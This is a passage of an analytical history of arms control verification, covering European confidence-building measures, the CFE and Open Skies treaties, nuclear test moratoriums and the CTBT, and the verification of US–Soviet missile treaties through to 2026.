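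Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, removed the main obstacles. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that in January 1986 he put off the Soviet demand that the agreement cover naval activity. Late that summer he sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, to Stockholm to accept aerial inspection. The conference reached agreement within weeks.

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), usually called the Stockholm Document, required 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Hosts had to invite observers from all the other states to exercises with at least 17,000 troops. Each state also had to send the others a calendar of the next year's exercises by 15 November. A state could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the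 calendar, and one with more than 75,000 needed about two years' notice. These last rules went beyond confidence-building as most diplomats understood it, since they prohibited large exercises that had not been announced far enough ahead.

The document also had gaps. NATO had asked for an exchange of data on where units were based in peacetime, but the document did not include one. A government that ordered an exercise without warning its own troops had to notify other states only when the exercise began, and had to admit observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours.

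### Inspectors in the field

Under the Stockholm Document, a state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons for the request, but the dispute could not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. They sent their report to all 35 participating states.

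The host's officers accompanied the inspection team everywhere, and the host could close off military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft as long as it kept the restricted areas small. Inspectors could therefore see whether a division was in the field without seeing inside its tanks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, negotiators spent many hours on flight details so that an American team over the Soviet Union would go exactly where it wanted.

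No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Three inspections were few for all Soviet territory west of the Urals, and a state could in theory have asked its allies to use up the quota with friendly inspections. In a statement attached to the document, the participants committed not to abuse their alliances in this way.

Four American officers carried out the first inspection in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. They found nothing that contradicted the Soviet notification, and their hosts cooperated. Later that year British officers inspected an exercise in East Germany and Soviet officers inspected one in Turkey. By the time treaty negotiations opened, both alliances had hosted and conducted inspections, and neither had suffered an obvious loss of secrets.

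States also adjusted their exercises to the new rules. Warsaw Pact writers complained that NATO armies were shrinking exercises to avoid announcing them. They noted that West Germany planned four divisional exercises above the threshold for 1987, down from seven in 1986, and kept others at 10,000 to 12,000 troops. The complaint had some merit, but smaller exercises were also less useful as cover for an attack.

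### The Vienna Document and the treaty

In January 1989 the CSCE states agreed to hold two sets of talks in Vienna. All 35 would work on improving the Stockholm measures, while the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would negotiate limits on their forces. Both talks opened that March and finished in November 1990. The talks among all 35 produced the Vienna Document, which kept the Stockholm thresholds and added the data exchange NATO had wanted in 1984. Governments now told each other every year where their units were based and what major weapons they held, and they accepted short "evaluation visits" to check the information.

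Two days later, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE); East Germany had ceased to exist by then. The treaty allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

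| | Final Act (1975) | Stockholm Document (1986) | Vienna Document (1990) | CFE (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops | Exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | The same exercises, plus data on forces | Holdings of five types of weapon |
| Notice of exercises | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days | None required |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus up to 15 evaluation visits | A share of its declared units and depots: 15% a year once reductions were complete |
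| Can the host refuse? | Yes, observers come by invitation | No, within the quota | No, within the quota | Not at declared sites, but it can refuse a challenge inspection elsewhere |
| Legal status | Politically binding, with notification "voluntary" | Politically binding | Politically binding | Treaty, in force from 1992 |

The CFE inspection rules resemble the Stockholm rules so closely that the negotiators must have borrowed from them. The treaty kept the 36 hours' notice, the 48 hours on site and the use of areas specified by the inspecting state. Stockholm's flat limit of three visits had favoured the Soviet Union, which had far more units than anyone else, so the treaty tied the quota to the number of units and depots a party declared. Teams grew to as many as nine people, who could compare their counts with the host's figures.

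The treaty was less intrusive than the earlier Stockholm Document in one respect: it let hosts refuse some inspections. If a party suspected that tanks were hidden at an undeclared place, the host could turn the inspectors away, provided it gave reasonable assurance that none were there. The access required under the Stockholm Document would have exposed much more if applied to the treaty, because inspectors looking for hidden tanks may want to open any large building, whereas those looking for an exercise need to see open country.

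Precise limits made evasion easier to identify. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's zone. Moscow then claimed that three of its motor rifle divisions belonged to the navy and did not count. Western governments delayed ratification until Moscow gave way on the divisions in June 1991.

### Did the measures produce the treaty?

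While diplomats were negotiating these measures, separate talks on cutting troops in central Europe made little progress. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks opened in Vienna in 1973, after NATO had made them a condition for attending the CSCE, and closed in February 1989 without an agreement. The two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had in the region, and Western estimates exceeded the Eastern figures by well over 100,000. Western negotiators also wanted up to 18 inspections a year and permanent observation posts at entry and exit points, but Moscow would not accept those terms.

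There is no sign that notifying manoeuvres helped the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks, as it should have if it built enough trust for a treaty. However, a notice that a division will exercise in October does not show how many soldiers are in barracks, which was the point in dispute. The failure of MBFR is therefore good evidence against the view that any regular contact makes limits easier to agree. It is only weak evidence against inspections, because they began less than two years before the talks closed.

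The CFE negotiators avoided the old dispute over troop numbers by counting weapons, which are easier to count than soldiers. They dealt with troops in a separate 1992 text that was only politically binding.

The dates favor the political explanation. Gorbachev proposed cutting conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals in April 1986, five months before the Stockholm conference finished and before any inspections that could have influenced him. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at missile sites in December 1987, little more than three months after the visit near Minsk. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that it would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe, whatever NATO did. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe while the CFE talks were under way, and their successors wanted Soviet troops to leave.

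Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, argues in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance and the Challenge of the Next Agreement* that an easing of tensions made the arms control achievements of the period possible, including the CFE treaty and the Vienna Document. In *No Losers*, Perkovich reports a harsher version of the argument from Cold War critics, who said that states can agree on arms control only when relations are so good that they no longer need it.

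Perkovich thinks the influence runs both ways, and that pursuing restraint can help create better relations. Paul Cerjan, president of the National Defense University, credited the Helsinki process with standing agreements on security and a framework for dialogue in his foreword to the university's book on the subject. Both claims are plausible but hard to test, because the talks and the improvement in relations overlapped.

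The Madrid meeting provides better evidence for the measures, because there a negotiation about confidence-building secured something the later treaty needed. The Soviet Union accepted a zone reaching to the Urals by 1983, before Gorbachev took power and during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. MBFR had never covered Soviet territory. When Gorbachev proposed cuts in 1986, he used the area the CSCE had adopted, and the CFE treaty kept it.

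If confidence-building measures helped produce the CFE Treaty, they were the Stockholm measures and those that came before them. The Vienna Document came too late, because other diplomats in the same city finished the treaty only two days after it. The Stockholm measures gave negotiators an agreed zone, a tested inspection procedure and officers who had used it, which probably helps explain why the CFE talks needed only twenty months. They do not explain why Moscow wanted an agreement. Without Gorbachev, or someone with similar aims, the Stockholm conference would most likely have ended with a few general declarations, and MBFR would have continued.

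### What remains in 2026

The CFE treaty was out of date before it took effect because it balanced two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. In 1999 the parties agreed on a version with national ceilings, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped providing data and accepting inspections. It left the treaty in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it. The treaty still formally exists, but it no longer limits the forces it was written for.

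The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, was also binding, but it was in effect a confidence-building measure. It allowed its parties to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it. Its legal form did not prevent disputes over access. In 2015 the United States accused Russia of blocking flights over parts of Kaliningrad and near Georgia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2015). In May 2020 Washington announced that it would leave, citing Russian noncompliance among its reasons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). The United States left that November and Russia in December 2021. The treaty stayed in force for the remaining parties, but most were NATO members with little reason to photograph one another. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*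 (2026) describes both treaties as having come to a "de facto end".

The Vienna Document lasted longer, though with less and less effect. Its members lowered the notification threshold to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks in 1992 and last revised the text in 2011. Russia often used the exception, dating from Stockholm, for exercises held without warning to the troops. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for the exercise Zapad-2017, just under the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers under the full procedure. Western governments believed the true number was several times higher.

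The document also let a state demand that another state explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine did so in February 2022, as Russian forces gathered on its border, and Russia did not answer. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The request put Russia's refusal on record, but other governments could already see the build-up in satellite images. Russia stopped supplying its annual data in 2023.

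Russia still nominally participates in the Vienna Document, unlike the treaties. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has a chapter on the document, with separate sections on Russia, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general proposed modernising it, with less emphasis on equal numbers and more on avoiding threatening behaviour. There is little prospect of this. In September Russia's delegate in Vienna accused Western states of ending a series of OSCE military agreements, according to Novosti's *ZAPAD SE ZAGLAVLJUJE U MILITARIZACIJI*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026) reports that on 4 December Russia and Belarus said conditions were not right to discuss updating conventional arms control. NATO's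 European members are also rearming. SIPRI (2026) finds that European states' imports of major arms more than trebled between 2016–20 and 2021–25.

The politically binding documents lasted longer than the treaties. Russia carried out the CFE treaty for about fifteen years after it took effect and Open Skies for almost twenty, while the inspections that began near Minsk in 1987 continued, under successive documents, into the 2020s. The documents lasted partly because they required less of governments, which could keep forces of any size, plan exercises around the thresholds and ignore awkward questions without formally withdrawing from anything. The CFE treaty achieved far more in less time, and Russia's withdrawal did not restore the weapons that the parties had destroyed.

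## Nuclear testing: from moratoriums to a ban that is not in force

European governments announced their military exercises long before they limited any weapons, whereas the nuclear powers began with limits. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing under public pledges, before they had agreed on any way to verify them. Four treaties on testing followed, in 1963, 1974, 1976 and 1996. The 1996 treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, has the best monitoring of the four but is the only one that has never taken effect.

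### The moratorium of 1958–61

Fear of radioactive fallout pushed governments towards halting nuclear tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with about twice the expected force, and its fallout contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest test series so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing.

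President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the others did the same. All three governments hurried through more tests in September and October.

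The American pledge was short and conditional. Eisenhower extended it by two months in 1959, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. At the end of that year he declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. The pause therefore continued for another twenty months without an American promise not to test.

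Talks on a permanent ban dragged on in Geneva. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections. American scientists then produced data that wrongly suggested the experts had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes. By the spring of 1960 the two sides were nevertheless close to a partial agreement, but the chance was lost in May, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

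The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the four nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

Inspectors could hardly have saved the moratorium, because Moscow ended it openly. However, a large test series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have begun preparing while the moratorium still held, which the pledges did not forbid. The 1963 treaty at least requires three months' notice of withdrawal. Kennedy drew a broader lesson and said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

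### Three inspections or seven

American negotiators wanted to visit the sites of some of the tremors that instruments could not explain. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 visits a year, a figure that Burr and Montford trace to the idea of sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. The chance that they would visit at least one test site depends on the quota:

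| Inspections a year | Who would accept the figure | Chance of visiting at least one of ten test sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Khrushchev, in December 1962 | 27% |
| 5 | Kennedy, if the two sides agreed on procedures | 42% |
| 7 | The American position in early 1963 | 53% |
| 20 | The earlier American position | 90% |

Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also have reached the right place and found nothing. Having seven inspections instead of three would have raised the chance of inspecting the site of a single secret test from 3 to 7 per cent, a difference that mattered to a state planning a long series.

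Khrushchev made his offer in a letter of 19 December 1962. He wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied saying this. Washington lowered its demand to seven, but Moscow would not accept more than three. Kennedy had little room to concede more because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, and their opposition could have blocked a treaty in the Senate.

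When negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. Kimball and Boese report that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A 1963 American government paper, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, also concluded that Moscow mainly feared revealing targets for a first strike. This evidence fits the transparency–security trade-off but does not explain why Khrushchev had offered three inspections seven months earlier, when his forces were no stronger. He may have withdrawn the offer because Washington had refused it and a treaty without inspections was now available.

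That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. Each government could look for violations with its own aircraft, sensors and satellites. Negotiators finished in ten days, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October 1963.

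Ease of verification helps explain what the treaty covered, but politics better explains its timing. Khrushchev had rejected a limited ban when the United States proposed it in 1959, 1961 and 1962, although it needed no inspectors. By the summer of 1963 he had been through the Cuban missile crisis and was quarrelling openly with China. The American negotiator Averell Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing.

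The Joint Chiefs supported the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty in return for a promise of vigorous underground testing. With the fallout largely gone, the public also lost interest in a complete ban. The binding treaty thus relieved pressure for further limits, an effect critics usually expect from voluntary pledges. Underground testing continued for three decades. In January 1991, a group of non-nuclear states tried to amend the treaty to ban all tests, but the United States blocked them, according to the State Department's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

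### The threshold treaties and the Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Neither country ratified either treaty until 1990, although both said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

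President Carter set the treaties aside in the hope of a complete ban. The Reagan administration then accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding 150 kilotons, and the treaties remained in what Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* calls "Senate limbo". The 1974 treaty would have helped settle the accusation, because it required each side to give the other the exact yields of past tests for calibration. But the two sides were to exchange this data only once the treaty was ratified, and doubts about Soviet compliance prevented ratification.

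Calibration mattered because rock varies. The Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock that carries seismic waves well, while the hotter rock under Nevada weakens them. As a rough approximation, an explosion of Y kilotons produces a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y in Kazakhstan, and 4.05 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y in Nevada.

A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would register at about magnitude 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would estimate the yield at about 510 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts knew about the difference and made some allowance for it, but disagreed about how much to allow.

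In August 1985 Gorbachev began a Soviet moratorium and invited the United States to join. During the moratorium, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February 1987, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology. The American group then had to switch off its instruments whenever the Soviet Union tested. A few weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing, Reagan had asked the Senate to approve the two threshold treaties, on condition that they would not take effect until the United States could verify them.

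The two governments resolved the impasse through the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each explosion had a planned yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. The visiting scientists lowered a cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses sent down the cable showed how fast it was shortening. This gave the speed of the shock wave, which the scientists could use to calculate the yield. Both sides also took seismic readings and exchanged data on five earlier tests at each site to adjust their formulas for the local rock.

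The cable method was highly intrusive because it required foreigners to work within a few metres of a nuclear device. Negotiators made it acceptable by restricting the equipment to measuring the shock wave, without recording signals that might reveal the weapon's design. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new protocols that allowed such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for those above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0, and they took effect that December.

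The experiment provided a tested procedure for the protocols and a way for Washington to drop its objection. It probably did less to settle whether Moscow had cheated, since many seismologists already thought the evidence was consistent with the limit, and the CIA had lowered its estimates of Soviet yields in 1986. Relations were also improving quickly for other reasons. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaties took effect, so American inspectors had no tests to measure under them.

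### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts. Seismologists from East, West and neutral countries were to work out how states could pool their seismic readings to detect nuclear tests. Each government decided which data to contribute, so the group was a confidence-building measure, though an unusually technical one.

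The experts proposed a worldwide network of about 50 stations in 1978 and then tested it in three stages. In 1984 stations in several dozen countries exchanged basic measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, over the telegraph links of the world's weather services. A second trial in 1991 added complete recordings of the ground's motion, which give far more evidence of whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it, and experimental data centres in four capitals compared their results. The third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating a complete ban. One set of stations sent data continuously to a centre near Washington, which requested data from a second set when an event needed a closer look.

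The 1996 treaty adopted this two-tier design, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Daley treats the group's work as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but notes that it took two decades and had the support of established arms control institutions. The group's work is a stronger example of a confidence-building measure preparing for verification than the European exercises, because the treaty used much of what the scientists had built. Their work covered only seismology, and the negotiators of the 1990s added sensors for sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles.

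The group saved time once governments had decided to negotiate, but it did not bring about the treaty. Its 1978 design was available when American, British and Soviet talks on a complete ban lapsed in 1980, and throughout the following decade, when the US government did not want a ban.

### A working network and an unfinished treaty

The decision to negotiate came after a new round of moratoriums. The Soviet Union announced one in October 1991 and France in April 1992. In the United States, Congress imposed a nine-month halt by law in 1992 and prohibited American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Domestic law thus reinforced the American pledge, though India's tests in 1998 met the condition for lifting the prohibition. States without nuclear weapons wanted a complete test ban, and in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they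 obtained a promise of one by the end of 1996.

France and China both finished a last series of tests before signing the treaty. China's moratorium dates from its final test in July 1996, and China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presents the thirty-year moratorium as a sign of restraint. A less generous explanation is that the established nuclear powers had already learned most of what they needed from testing. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could rely increasingly on computer models, so a ban would require little of it while stopping newcomers from catching up. China had carried out only 45 tests, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), so new tests may be more useful to China than to the United States.

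The conference in Geneva worked by consensus, and India refused to agree, objecting that the text did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a set date. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September 1996. *30 years later* (2026), by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), calls this an unusual end to such a negotiation.

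States adopted the CTBT by vote despite India's opposition, but India can still prevent it from taking effect. The treaty requires ratification by 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, and nine of these ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026). Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) reports that the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications by August 2026.

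The monitoring network works even though the test-ban treaty is not in force. Governments created a commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, to build it in advance, and by February 2026 it had certified 307 of the planned 337 facilities. The network can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, and it detected all six North Korean tests. In 1958, the Geneva experts had hoped to detect nine in ten underground tests ten times that size.

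Good verification has not been enough to bring the CTBT into force. Of the nine states whose ratification is still needed, only the United States treated verification as a major issue. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads. Better sensors could have resolved only the first objection. They would not have met India's demand for a timetable for disarmament or changed North Korea's wish to test because it wanted the bomb.

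The verification system is also incomplete, because the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force, and any state can refuse inspectors until then. Once the treaty is in force, an inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. The inspected state could then restrict access to sensitive places but could not refuse the inspection.

Although the treaty is not in force, states that have signed it must refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose while they decide whether to ratify. That is more than a moratorium requires, but other governments still cannot send inspectors and have no agreed procedure for settling an accusation.

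### Accusations and threats in 2025–26

In October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said the phrase referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, accused Russia of "supercritical" tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, however briefly. He also said China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, muffled it to hide it from seismic monitors, and prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He did not give a yield for the 2020 test. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken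 its obligations as a signatory.

The same day, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's denial, which relied on Floyd's reply. But on 17 February Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes, and that these data alone could not establish the cause. American officials based their accusation on a signal from one of the network's stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

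Floyd's figures neither confirm the accusation nor clear China. In 1966, the United States set off a 380-ton nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. With the same muffling, a 350-ton explosion would look like one of 5 tons, a hundredth of the smallest explosion the network can reliably identify. When PISM, a Polish research institute, reviewed the American claim later that month in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), no other government had confirmed it. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reported in October that the United States had since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise muffled tests.

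Russia denies testing and has tied its restraint to Washington's. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). In September 2026 the foreign ministry called Trump's order to prepare for tests a direct threat to the moratorium, state broadcaster RT reported in *Захарова* (2026). Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, has since urged all nuclear-armed states to keep their voluntary moratoriums, but he thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*.

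By late November 2026 no government had announced a nuclear test since North Korea's in 2017. The moratoriums that began in the 1990s have lasted about ten times as long as the 1958 moratorium, but they too are conditional promises that each government can end on its own. The network that monitors them is short of money, and *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that this threatens its work.

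## American and Russian nuclear arsenals: inspected treaties and uninspected pledges

Washington and Moscow first limited the missiles that carry nuclear warheads in 1972, nine years after they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. They have since tried treaties verified by satellite, treaties with inspectors at bases and factories, a treaty that never took effect, and a set of pledges that neither side could check. Because the same two rivals made all these agreements, we can compare the designs fairly directly, although relations between them changed a lot from one agreement to the next.

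| Agreement | What it limited | How each side could check | Legal status | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Binding for five years | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| SALT II (1979) | Missile launchers and bombers | The same | Signed but never ratified | The United States dropped the limits in 1986 |
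| INF treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, plus inspections until 2001 | In force from 1988 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | In force from 1994 | Expired in 2009 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991–92) | Short-range nuclear weapons | No agreed method | Unilateral pledges | Russia disowned them in 2004 and reaffirmed them in 2018 |
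| New START (2010) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | In force from 2011 | Expired in February 2026 |

### Missiles that satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors. According to documents and memoirs that Coe and Vaynman cite, American officials did not really want inspectors either, because visits to production plants might have revealed how American warheads worked.

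The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a similar freeze in 1972, SALT I, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the difference. Satellites could reliably photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

Better satellites explain why the two sides could do without inspectors, but the Soviet build-up probably explains better why Moscow was ready to accept a freeze by 1972. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so they were already available when the 1964 freeze proposal failed, although later ones took much sharper pictures. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have made that lead permanent.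 By 1972 the Soviet Union had more than the United States.

Counting launchers had a serious drawback, because both sides could put several warheads on each missile. They did so, and their stocks of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

SALT I expired in October 1977, before its successor was ready. Each government announced separately that it would keep to the limits while talks continued, so voluntary pledges replaced a binding agreement. SALT II, signed in 1979, set an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, falling later to 2,250. The Senate never approved the treaty, so these limits also depended on reciprocal pledges.

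Negotiators designed SALT II so that satellites could check it. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as carrying several, regardless of what it held. Although the treaty was not in force, American engineers added rounded fairings to the wings of B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could tell them from other B-52s.

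Both sides retired older missiles and submarines as they introduced new ones, but the Soviet Union never cut the roughly 250 launchers and bombers needed to reach the lower ceiling. Washington also accused it of encoding the radio signals from its missile tests and of developing a second new type of intercontinental missile when the treaty allowed only one. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits, and that November it exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

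The reciprocal promises lasted about seven years and, for most of that time, required little of either side because both were retiring old weapons. By 1986 the United States was introducing new submarines and cruise missiles and would have had to retire more weapons to make room for them. The Soviet violations gave Reagan a reason to end the policy, but he also had more to gain from ending it than a few years earlier.

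### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could reach most of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. These intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not count them the way they counted silos.

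American negotiators wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere", which meant almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet negotiators refused because they thought inspectors would study the weaknesses of Soviet weapons. The talks collapsed in November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out over the arrival of the first American missiles in Europe. The two sides also disagreed about how many missiles each could keep and whether British and French missiles counted, so inspection may not have been the largest obstacle.

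Washington asked Moscow for access that it would not have granted in return. Coe and Vaynman note that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they considered unsafe for the United States because they expected Moscow to refuse and could then claim the moral high ground. Coe and Vaynman place the "anytime, anywhere" proposal in the talks of 1980 to 1983, but many of the American objections they cite date from 1987, when a treaty was close and officials had to consider what Soviet visitors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

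Moscow, by contrast, was becoming more open to inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections in Europe would give the Soviet Union useful information about American forces. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him because they had come to think the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than protecting the country. Inspections would also give Gorbachev more oversight of his own armed forces.

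In April 1987 Gorbachev offered the American secretary of state, George Shultz, very intrusive inspections. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans wanted to stand at the gates of missile factories, while the Soviet Union was proposing to let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but working papers from Gorbachev's advisers show that they had seriously considered factory inspections.

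The most difficult gate to monitor was at the Votkinsk missile plant, west of the Urals. The plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and was making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that would remain legal. The two looked similar from the outside and had identical first stages. American inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister that left the plant, but they would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25, and the Pentagon did not want Soviet inspectors doing the same in the United States.

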